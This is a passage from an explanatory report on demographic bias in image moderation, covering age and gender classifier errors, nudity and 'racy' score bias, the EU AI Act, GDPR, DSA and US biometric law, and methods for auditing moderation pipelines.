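The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has no group figures either, but it shows how much a monitor's recall depends on the pictures it receives. The 87.3% recall mentioned earlier was for the generator's ordinary mode. In "thinking" mode, in which the generator more often turns a bad request into a safe picture, OpenAI found that the monitor's recall was only 76.9%. The generator had probably already dealt with the obvious cases and left the monitor with harder ones. Recall measured on one mix of pictures may be wrong for another, including one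 with different people in it.

### An account holder's selfie and a person in a picture

The best public figures on age errors by group come from tests of software built mostly to check the ages of account holders rather than to moderate content. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps. The user takes a selfie, and software locates the face and checks that a living person is in front of the camera. A model then estimates the user's age, and the service compares the estimate with a "challenge age" set well above the legal limit. For a limit of 18, the usual challenge age is 25. Anyone estimated to be younger than 25 has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document or a credit card.

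The result applies to the account. It can determine, for instance, who falls under the two-hour daily limit for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, part of a consent judgment that a US federal judge signed in August 2026 (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). It doesn't show who appears in the account holder's posts, since a verified 40-year-old may upload a picture of their daughter and a 15-year-old may upload a film poster.

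Estimating the age of a person in a picture is much harder than checking the age of a user at a camera. The person may be small in the frame, turned away, one of several, or drawn. Nobody can ask them to face the camera again, and they may not know that the picture exists. There is usually no document to check the estimate against, so it stands unless a human reviewer looks at the picture, and the reviewer is also guessing from the same face.

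A safety margin does more harm to adults in moderation because there is no fallback check. Rijo reports that when one vendor's challenge age rose from 25 to 31, the share of underage people who passed fell from 2.9% to 0.3%, while the share of adults wrongly challenged rose from 8.2% to 19.9%. In a selfie check, those adults spend a minute scanning a passport. A moderation pipeline with the same margin would treat pictures of a fifth of adults as pictures of children.

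Estimates also vary between photographs of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six age estimation programs on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost every day since 2000. Even the most consistent program's estimates had a standard deviation of more than two years from day to day, and all six programs overestimated his age by around five years. If a woman's estimates average 19 with a standard deviation of two years, about 31% of her photographs will be estimated as under 18. A pipeline would then apply the stricter rule to some of her pictures and the ordinary rule to others taken the same week.

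### Age errors by sex and region of birth

NIST runs an open test to which any developer can submit age estimation software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's photographs, about eleven million images from visa applications, arrests, immigration offices and border crossings. The true ages come from official records. This is a big advantage over the FairFace dataset, whose age labels are onlookers' guesses, because a guess can label a child who looks 20 as an adult.

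NIST uses six regions of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. *cognitec_001* (2026), NIST's results page for one program, lists the countries in each. West Africa, for example, covers Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal and five other countries. None of the regions includes Latin America or the Middle East, so the regional results don't measure how well the software performs on two of the groups that race classifiers confuse most.

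The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in years between estimated and true age, for a program from the company Regula as of August 2025. The program was among the most accurate in the test.

| Region of birth | Women, office photo | Men, office photo | Women, border webcam | Men, border webcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| West Africa | 3.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
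| South Asia | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| South East Asia | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| East Asia | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| East Europe | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Errors are larger for women than for men in every region and on both kinds of photograph. This is typical, since 24 of the 33 programs in the August 2025 results had larger errors for women in all six regions on the office photographs. Errors are larger for every group on the webcam photographs, which have poorer lighting and more turned heads, and are likely to be larger still on ordinary uploads.

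A difference of a year or two in average error has a large effect near an age cutoff. Suppose errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. Among 20-year-olds photographed in an office, about 31% would be estimated as under 18 with an average error of 3.3 years, as for West African women, and about 16% with an average error of 1.6 years, as for East European men. The same shares of 16-year-olds would be estimated as adults.

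In practice, age estimates are skewed above or below the true age, and the direction matters. NIST counts a false positive when the software judges an underage person old enough. A moderation team looking for minors would call the same mistake a false negative, so anyone using NIST's rates for moderation has to swap the two terms. On the office photographs, 30 of the 33 programs estimated girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older more often than boys of the same ages. Regula's program did so for 1.2% of girls and 0.3% of boys, and the newest of three programs from the British company Yoti did so for 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. Hanaoka and colleagues caution that the ages within these samples are uneven, which could account for part of the gap because 17-year-olds are judged 25 or older far more often than 14-year-olds, but this seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

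An update can change which group fares worst, as happened between two versions of a program from the company Neurotechnology. The figures are the shares of 17-year-old boys whom each version estimated to be 25 or older.

| Region of birth | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 84% | 10% |
| East Africa | 76% | 12% |
| East Asia | 36% | 37% |
| South East Asia | 28% | 26% |
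| South Asia | 20% | 20% |
| East Europe | 6% | 6% |

The later version is much better for African boys but no better for anyone else. East Asian boys, previously in the middle of the table, now have the highest error rate, though their own rate barely changed. A team that had tested the earlier version and added extra human review for African faces would now be directing that review to the wrong group.

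The newest programs estimate age more accurately. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that a program from ROC set record low errors in February 2026 for West African women (2.9 years), West African men (2.5) and South Asian women (2.5). Six months earlier, the best figure for West African women on office photographs was 3.3. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both average errors and the gaps between groups were still falling among the programs added in May 2026. One of these, from Entrust, wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young, so whether software does worse on women or men depends on which mistake is counted. NIST updated its results again on 29 July 2026.

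Age-estimation software can perform well with a seven-year margin and still misclassify many teenagers without it. The May update placed Cognitec's newest program in the top five for the challenge age of 25. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports that Cognitec's programs classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18 on all four sets of photographs. A 16-year-old passes a challenge age of 25 only if the software overestimates their age by nine years, but an overestimate of two years is enough to cross 18. Errors centred on the true age, however large, would not put more than half of 16-year-olds over 18, so the software must be systematically overestimating these teenagers' ages.

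This is the opposite of the bias OpenAI warned about in 2024. Both biases may exist, in different programs or for different groups. Overestimating age is the more serious problem for child safety, because the affected teenagers lose the protection of the stricter rule and nobody complains. An adult whose picture a platform wrongly refuses can appeal.

A moderation pipeline that switches rules at 18 lacks the seven-year margin of a challenge-25 check unless its designers build one in. A platform therefore needs to ask vendors what share of 16- and 17-year-olds the classifier puts over 18, by sex and region, on pictures like the platform's own. Average errors and challenge-25 results don't measure this.

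### Detectors with male and female chests

Some nudity rules, including Meta's, treat women's and men's chests differently, so software that enforces them needs a way to tell the two apart. NudeNet, a free nudity detector, draws a box around each body part it finds and labels it, with separate labels for "exposed female breast" and "exposed male breast". A developer who wants to copy Meta's rule acts on the female label and ignores the male one.

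The gender estimate in this design comes from the chest, so the picture need not include a face. NudeNet also labels faces as male or female, but it doesn't require the two labels to match, so it can label a face male and the chest below it female. A developer could send such pictures to a reviewer. That would help some men with larger chests and some trans men, but only when the software labels their faces male, and commercial gender classifiers misgender trans men far more often than other men.

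Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many men when most of the bare chests on a platform are men's. Suppose that a detector labels 98% of bare chests correctly, for men and women alike, and that 95% of the bare chests on a platform are men's, because of sport and beaches. Among 100,000 such pictures, it would label 4,900 of the 5,000 women's chests female, along with 1,900 of the 95,000 men's. So 28% of the pictures it labeled female would show men, whose bare chests the platform allows. Those men wouldn't be a random sample, since a detector is most likely to mislabel men whose bodies differ from the typical man's in its training pictures.

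In January 2023 the Oversight Board ruled on two Instagram posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The posts showed them bare-chested with their nipples covered, and in the captions they discussed transgender healthcare and raised money for one partner's chest surgery. Meta's automated systems flagged the posts, other users reported them, and Meta removed both under its rule against sexual solicitation, not for nudity. After the couple appealed to the Board, Meta restored the posts and accepted that the removals were mistakes.

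A perfect gender classifier wouldn't have prevented the removal of the two posts, which showed bare chests with covered nipples, because Meta allowed covered nipples for anyone. The posts were probably removed because they combined bare chests with a link to a fundraising page, which resembles an advert for sexual services. Meta's Oversight Board also objected that the nudity rule rests on a binary view of gender, which leaves it unclear how the rule applies to intersex, transgender and non-binary people. It recommended criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender. Meta restored the posts but didn't adopt a sex-neutral standard, and its nudity policy still singles out the female nipple.

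A sex-neutral rule would remove the need for a gender estimate. The platform could allow all bare chests, restrict them all, or restrict only pictures with signs of sexual activity. I think the last option is the most attractive, since the classifier would at least look for what the rule restricts. But there are serious reasons for the current rule. Many viewers and some countries' laws treat women's chests differently from men's. Removing every picture that shows a female nipple also removes intimate pictures posted without consent, and much of this abuse targets women. Software can't detect consent in a photograph, so a platform that dropped the rule would depend more on victims' reports.

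### Scores for "racy" pictures

A moderation pipeline can treat men and women differently even when its rules don't mention gender. Several companies sell classifiers that score how "racy" (suggestive but not explicit) a picture is, and platforms can use these scores to show a post to fewer people. In a 2023 investigation for *The Guardian*, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested several of these products and found that they rated pictures of women in everyday situations as more suggestive than comparable pictures of men.

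In one test, Mauro photographed himself bare-chested, and Microsoft's classifier gave the picture a racy score of 22%. When he put on a bra, which covered more of him, the score rose to 97%. A test of one man and one product can't show how large the bias is on real traffic, but it does show that the score responded to an item of women's clothing and not to the amount of skin. This is the same kind of shortcut as a gender classifier relying on long hair.

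Leu and colleagues audited three filters for "not safe for work" content. If a platform had equal numbers of harmless pictures of women and men and used the worst of these filters, pictures of women would make up 96% of those wrongly flagged. The other two filters had much smaller gender gaps, so a developer can avoid most of this disparity by comparing products before buying one.

Bias in nudity scores also interacts with the use of different thresholds for adults and children. A filter that overrates nudity in women's pictures puts more of them between the two thresholds, where the outcome depends on the estimated age. Many programs also estimate age less accurately for women. With these programs, a 20-year-old woman in a summer dress is more likely than a man of the same age both to have a picture in that range and to be given a badly wrong age. Testing the nudity score and the age classifier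 separately would show two moderate gaps but miss their combined effect, which can be measured only by testing the final decisions.

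## Legal limits on inferring race, gender and age from faces

In the European Union, a company generally may not use software to infer a person's race from their face, however accurate the software is, but the company may estimate the person's gender or age. The United States has no federal law against inferring race, gender or age from faces, but Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry.

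Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bars companies from selling, supplying or using systems that categorise people individually from biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The list does not include gender or age. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the wording now in force.

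The ban has applied since February 2025. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's legal analysis series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament and Council law amending the Act, extended the European Commission's enforcement powers to AI built into very large online platforms.

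According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only when five conditions hold together:

- Someone supplies or uses the AI system.
- It is a biometric categorisation system, meaning that it sorts people into categories by their bodies or behaviour.
- It categorises individuals, not a crowd as a whole.
- It relies on their biometric data.
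- Its aim is to infer one of the listed traits.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

The AI Act's ban can apply to the FairFace model even though the model identifies nobody. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act's definition of biometric data is wider than the one in EU data protection law, and covers data that can't identify anyone uniquely. The definition excludes data about the dead, so a racist meme made from a photograph of a long-dead politician would fall outside the ban, but a classifier can't tell whether the person in a photograph is still alive.

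The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to banned practices, so downloading a free model is no defence. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. It exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, which would probably cover Zhu's entry in the hateful-memes competition but not the same code in a live filter.

### Race, ethnic origin and skin colour

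Biometric categorisation that is not banned can still be "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and technical documentation. The documentation must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems of this kind, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

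| Label inferred from a face | Position under the AI Act in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Race | Banned, except when labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired dataset |
| Ethnic origin | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Skin colour | Not banned |
| Gender or age | Not banned, and not high-risk in itself |

The last row and the one on ethnic origin rest on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Under the Act, categorisation is high-risk when it infers "sensitive or protected" characteristics. The Commission takes these to be the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That list includes ethnic origin but not gender or age. A system that infers gender or age can still be high-risk under another heading because of its purpose. For example, the Commission says that cameras estimating travellers' age and gender at a border aren't high-risk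 in themselves, but could become so if officials use the results to assess the risk a foreigner poses.

The line between race and ethnic origin is hard to apply to FairFace, which treats Latino as a race. A company that renamed its race tags "ethnicity" would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that its system was now high-risk rather than banned. The model would still output "Black" and "White", and the Commission's chapters on biometric categorisation give no test for distinguishing race from ethnic origin.

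The Commission says the Act bans systems that claim to deduce race from a person's voice, but not systems that sort people by skin or eye colour. A team could therefore measure skin tone with the ITA formula described earlier without breaching the ban, though data protection law would still apply.

### Race tags in a meme detector

A detector built like Zhu's appears to meet all five conditions when a platform runs it on real posts. It analyses each face in order to infer and label the person's race. The Commission mainly worries that companies will treat people unfairly because of their category, for instance by denying them a service. A hate speech filter has the opposite purpose, but the Act has no general exception for good intentions.

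A platform's lawyers might first argue that the race tags are an ancillary feature. The Act's definition excludes categorisation that is both "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The Commission's examples are photo filters on social networks that categorise facial features so that users can edit their pictures, and filters that let shoppers try on a product. These filters are useless without the main service and can't work without analysing the face. A race tag in a meme detector isn't strictly necessary, because the detector works without it. In the experiments described earlier, the tags added at most about 0.02 to an AUROC near 0.8.

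A platform might also argue that its queue of uploaded memes is a "dataset" that it is filtering. The exception's wording doesn't rule this out, but the Commission illustrates it with training data, medical images and police evidence. If a live stream of posts counted as a dataset, companies could avoid most of the ban by calling their users' photographs one.

The Commission's draft guidelines treat a content moderation tool that scans text and pictures for illegal content as outside the high-risk category, even if the content reveals someone's political opinions. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the tool is excluded because it doesn't base its categories on biometrics. That reasoning doesn't cover a tool that tags people's race from their faces, because those tags are based on biometrics.

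A vision-language model that judges the whole meme and outputs only "hateful" or "benign" is less likely to fall under the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as focusing on the system's objective, so analysing faces is prohibited only if the system is intended to infer a listed trait. It also notes that the position is uncertain for systems that avoid explicit inference but produce similar outcomes. The ban therefore pushes developers away from race labels that an engineer can inspect and remove, and towards models that may use the same information undetected. This is a drawback, although the ban also stops platforms from building up records of their users' apparent race.

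### An under-18 classifier

A platform may use an under-18 classifier. The Commission's draft guidelines list age estimation, whether from faces or typing patterns, among the systems that aren't high-risk. Their examples are all checks on customers, such as keeping minors away from betting sites or tobacco machines. They don't discuss estimating the age of a person in someone else's photograph, but the Commission's reason, that age isn't sensitive data under the GDPR, applies equally there. The same reasoning applies to gender classifiers.

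An age label attached to an identifiable person is personal data, so the platform needs a lawful basis for creating it, such as a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires anyone using a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it. A platform can notify its account holders, but strangers in the background of their photos won't see the notice.

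The FairFace model computes scores for race every time it estimates age. A company that wants only the age should remove the seven race outputs from the network, which is a small change. Discarding the scores afterwards might satisfy a regulator, since the company never meant to infer race, but the company would have to prove that nobody used them.

### Sensitive data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, including data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. Photographs are not automatically sensitive, and a face measurement counts as sensitive biometric data only when its purpose is to identify someone uniquely. But a race label reveals racial origin whether or not it identifies anyone.

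The Future of Privacy Forum cites a case against Meta, C-252/21, in which the Court of Justice held that processing that allows sensitive information to be revealed counts as processing sensitive data. This applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. Wrong labels therefore get no exemption, which matters because the FairFace model mislabels most Latino faces. A company that escapes the AI Act's ban because it did not aim to infer race can still fall under Article 9 of the GDPR.

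Lawyers disagree about which law prevails when the GDPR allows something that the AI Act bans, such as a platform labelling users' race with their explicit consent. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the GDPR takes priority, since the AI Act is not meant to affect it, and asks for further guidance. The European Commission treats the ban as a further limit on what data protection law would otherwise permit. The Commission's reading seems better, because consent lifts the GDPR's own prohibition but doesn't entitle a company to process the data when another law forbids it.

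The Commission lists "attribute estimation", meaning software that assigns traits such as age, gender or ethnicity, as an example of individual categorisation. The Future of Privacy Forum also appears to misread this example, placing it among the systems that don't categorise individuals. Anyone relying on the Forum's reading to run the FairFace model on individual users would be taking a serious risk.

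### An offline bias audit

An offline audit may also need race labels, but the AI Act's ban doesn't cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets". The Commission explains that companies may need such labels to make sure that training data represents all groups equally. Balancing a dataset as Kärkkäinen and Joo did therefore fits the exception if the images were lawfully acquired. The lawsuits over Diversity in Faces showed that a photographer's licence may not be enough to establish this.

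Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* says the exception in Article 5(1)(g) allows labels only when they are strictly necessary, a condition that isn't in the text. This makes little practical difference for race labels, because the auditor also needs an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR, and the most useful one requires strict necessity.

That exception used to be Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which only providers of high-risk systems could use. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers developers and users of other AI systems. A nudity filter isn't usually high-risk, so its developer couldn't have relied on the old article. The European Parliament and Council justify the extension by calling bias correction a substantial public interest, which links it to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. Article 4a doesn't require developers of systems that aren't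 high-risk to look for bias.

The conditions are demanding:

- The auditor can't do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
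- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

An auditor therefore has to explain why generated faces are not enough. One good reason is that race classifiers score far higher on generated faces than on ordinary photographs, so an audit using generated faces would miss errors. The ban on sharing is harder to work around, as it would prevent a company from publishing its labelled test set under this article and may make it difficult to bring in an outside auditor. Because the data must be deleted, a team may also have to label new pictures to test the next version of its filter.

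In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities recommended that the exception let companies use sensitive data to counter bias only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, National Law Review reported.

### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

A platform that may lawfully use an age or gender label must still explain the moderation decisions it bases on that label. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their posts. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, and whether automated tools detected the post or made the decision.

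If a platform removes a 22-year-old's swimwear photograph because a classifier estimated her age at 16, a notice that reads only "We removed this for nudity, using automated tools" would omit the age estimate that led to the removal. Article 17 doesn't expressly require a platform to disclose each signal, but its reasons must be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision. A designer should therefore store the estimated age with the decision, so that the notice can mention it and a reviewer can check it.

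Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform. The platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, so running the same age classifier again doesn't count as an appeal. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 unless they run a very large platform, but they still have to give reasons for their moderation decisions.

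These rights go mainly to the person who posted or reported the picture. Someone who appears in another user's photograph is not told that software has labelled them a child or a woman, so they have little chance to object.

### Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to tell people in writing what biometric data it collects and for how long, and to obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

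Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as eye colour. A label such as "female, 20–29" therefore seems to fall outside the law, but the steps that produce it may not. Before the FairFace model classifies a face, dlib locates the corners of the eyes and the base of the nose to align the picture, and a plaintiff could argue that this is a scan of face geometry.

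Courts have disagreed about whether a scan must be able to identify the person. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that it must, and rejected a claim over numerical "face signatures" that Facebook had made of people who didn't use it. That reading favours attribute classifiers, but it doesn't bind the Illinois courts. An American platform can reduce its legal risk by immediately deleting the aligned crops and the network's internal values, so nobody can later use them for recognition.

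Texas has a similar law, which only its attorney general can enforce. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle a Texas case about face recognition. Neither state bans inferring race, so a race-tagging system that is illegal in the EU may be lawful in both.

### Vendors that withdrew the labels

Some companies stopped selling face-attribute labels before any law required it. In February 2020 Google told customers of Cloud Vision, its image-labelling service, that it would stop labelling people "man" or "woman" and use "person" instead. Google said that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance and that such labels could create or reinforce unfair bias. The first reason is close to Keyes's objection to gender recognition.

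IBM announced in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling.

Microsoft followed in June 2022, when it closed the gender and age features of its face service to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using them. It also withdrew emotion, hair and makeup labels. Microsoft was concerned that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or deny them services. Its gender classifier had come first in Kärkkäinen and Joo's test on the faces it detected, so poor accuracy wasn't the obvious problem. Microsoft kept the features for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

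In 2025, Amazon's Rekognition service still returned a binary gender and an estimated age range for each face. Amazon warns in its documentation that the gender label describes appearance, not identity, and advises against using it for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services. Removing a user's photograph because of that label would probably conflict with this advice. Face++ also offered gender and age labels, and the new programs in NIST's tests show that the market for age estimation is growing.

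A withdrawn feature may remain available in another product from the same company. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled gender in Elobaid's tests, years after Cloud Vision stopped offering the label. Anyone can still download the FairFace model, and no vendor can refuse a risky use, so a company that runs it on European users' faces is itself legally responsible.

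## Auditing a moderation pipeline for differences between groups

A team can audit a moderation pipeline for differences between groups in four steps:

1. Choose the error that matters most and compare its rate by group, from upload to final decision.
2. Change only the apparent race or gender of the person in test pictures, and count how many decisions change.
3. Run a balanced set of faces through the classifier and record which harmful labels each group attracts.
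4. Remove the race, gender or age signal and measure what the pipeline gains and loses.

The comparison of error rates shows whether real traffic has a gap at all, and the other three steps help to find its cause.

### Choosing an error and following it to the end

Wrongful removal mostly hurts the person who posted, while missed abuse hurts the people the post attacks. An auditor has to choose which of these errors to measure at the start because each requires a different sample.

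Auditors should compare false positive rates between groups to study wrongful removal, and false negative rates to study missed abuse. Comparing overall removal rates isn't enough, because they can differ even when the filter makes no errors. If 3% of the memes showing women are abusive and 1% of those showing men, a perfect filter would remove memes showing women at three times the rate. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls the difference in overall rates demographic disparity, and distinguishes it from differences among items with the same correct label.

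To measure wrongful removal, the auditor draws a random sample of uploads before any filter runs. Trained people judge each one against the rule without seeing what the pipeline did. The auditor then looks up each harmless post's outcome after human review and any appeal.

An audit that measures only the classifier can misidentify which group is worse off. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of harmless pictures of group A and 3% of group B, and reviewers reverse 80% of the flags on A and 60% of those on B. The pipeline then removes 1.0% of A's harmless pictures and 1.2% of B's, so group B is worse off.

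Missed abuse is harder to measure because it is rare. If 0.1% of posts are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful ones. The auditor can check more of the posts that users reported or that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If the auditor checks one in 1,000 low-scoring posts, each harmful one found there counts as 1,000 in the estimate.

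Published audits of image filters mostly test only the classifier and measure only false positives. Leu and colleagues didn't measure missed content because they had no reliable set of labelled explicit images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. The worst filter they tested flagged far more women than men. It also wrongly flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people, and 12.3% of people aged 15 to 29 and 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. It flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people.

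They advise caution about skin tone, since lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned ones by eight to one. They also report gender, skin tone and age separately, so an uneven share of young women could explain part of the gender and age gaps. There is more evidence for the gender gap. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artworks, and two of them had significantly higher false positive rates for images of women.

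Only the platform can run this step properly, because outsiders can test a whole platform only crudely. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), the investigation of "racy" scores described earlier, the journalists posted two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft's classifier had given the picture of two women a racy score of 96% and the picture of two men 14%. The women's picture got eight views in an hour and the men's got 655. The gap is suspicious, but the views on two posts can differ for many reasons, and the journalists couldn't see whether LinkedIn used that classifier.

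### Changing only the person in the picture

A gap in error rates doesn't show that the filter reacts to race or gender, because the groups may post different kinds of pictures. A paired test removes that difference. The auditor makes two versions of each harmless picture that differ only in the person's apparent race or gender, submits them separately and compares the decisions. Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs:

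| | Man's version flagged | Man's version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Woman's version not flagged | 10 | 910 |

Of 1,000 pictures, each with a woman's and a man's version, the filter flags 80 of the women's versions and 50 of the men's, a gap of three percentage points. Changing the gender changed 50 decisions, and in 40 of those the filter flagged only the woman's version. The margin of error on the gap is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points if the 1,000 women and 1,000 men had appeared in unrelated pictures. The auditor should report the number of changed decisions as well as the gap. If 25 decisions had changed in each direction, the gap would be zero, but gender would still have decided the outcome for 50 pictures.

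*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes an early counterfactual test that uses an image generator to change one facial attribute at a time and measures how a classifier's output changes.

Generators often change more than the auditor asked for. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) shows earlier tools producing a shirtless man for the word "tattoo" and a black-and-white photograph for "old". In a nudity audit, the missing shirt would invalidate the comparison. To prevent such changes, the paper's method edits only regions such as the face and hands. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) starts from real photographs and instructs the editor to keep the clothing, pose, background, expression and approximate age. Expression and lighting should stay constant because *Social Perception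 of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that expression affected CLIP's social judgements of faces more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age.

People still have to check the edits. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes 720 image pairs made from CelebA and 632 made from the newspaper photographs in LFW. Five annotators marked each pair as correct or incorrect.

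It is hard to decide how much to hold fixed between the two images in a test pair. Leu and colleagues found that their worst filter relied mainly on women's faces, in one picture even with a much more exposed man beside the woman. Pairs that differ only in the face should reveal that. But Microsoft's racy score jumped when a man put on a bra, and it was 99% when the bra was held next to him. A filter that reacted only to bras would treat both images in a face-only pair alike, yet most of its false positives would be pictures of women. An auditor of a nudity filter should therefore also test pairs that change the clothing, such as a man in swimming trunks and a woman in a bikini.

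Changing the person in a meme can change the correct answer, as in the benign confounders of Kiela and colleagues, so annotators should judge every edited meme again. The filter has made an error if its decision changes but the correct answer doesn't, or the reverse.

Apparent age is also difficult to audit. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests race and gender but leaves out age, although the FairFace dataset has age labels, because different answers for different ages are often reasonable. A child-safety rule, for example, requires a pipeline to treat images of children and adults differently. An audit can avoid this problem by comparing pairs of adults, such as a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old.

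Few published studies of image moderation or hateful-meme detection count how many decisions change when the group shown or mentioned is swapped. Hee and colleagues report individual false positives on memes, but no swapped versions to compare them with. The closest result is for text. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (2021) swapped gender references in comments and ran them through a hate speech classifier. The classifier favoured the female version in 55.9% of comments and the male version in 43.4%. A version counted as favoured if it got a lower hate score for a harmless comment or a higher one for a hateful comment, however small the difference. These figures don't show how many comments would have crossed a threshold, which is what a moderation team needs to know.

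The predictions of newer vision-language models still vary with who is pictured. *StylisticBias* (2026) measured the share of test scenarios in which a model's predictions differed significantly between groups. The average share was 78% for age, 76% for body type, 67% for ethnicity and 51% for gender. Gemma-4 had lower shares than Gemma-3 for all four attributes, but its share for ethnicity was still 72%. Significance depends partly on sample size, so these shares don't measure how large the differences were. An audit organised around race and gender would miss differences by body type, which the FairFace dataset doesn't label.

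### Harmful labels on a balanced set of faces

A balanced face set can show which harmful labels a classifier attaches to ordinary people. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a study from OpenAI, did this with 10,000 images from the FairFace dataset. CLIP scores how well a picture matches each phrase on a list, and the best match becomes the label, so a developer can create a new classifier by typing a new list. The study's list had 14 ordinary labels, one for each combination of race and gender, and seven harmful ones: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Since every picture showed an ordinary face, assigning any of these seven labels was an error.

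| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people almost twice as often as to any other group. It gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian people, and more often to men (16.5%) than to women (9.8%).

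The high figure for White people probably comes from the design of the label list. A picture gets a harmful label only if that label matches it better than all the ordinary ones. Captions on the web rarely mention that someone is White, so "White man" may be a weak match for a picture of a White man, and "suspicious person" can then match better. East Asian faces may have had a much stronger match among the ordinary labels.

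The results by age support this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that CLIP gave harmful labels most often to people under 20, so they added the single word "child" to the list and ran the test again. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives the share of people who received any of the seven harmful labels:

| Perceived age | Original list | With "child" added |
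|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
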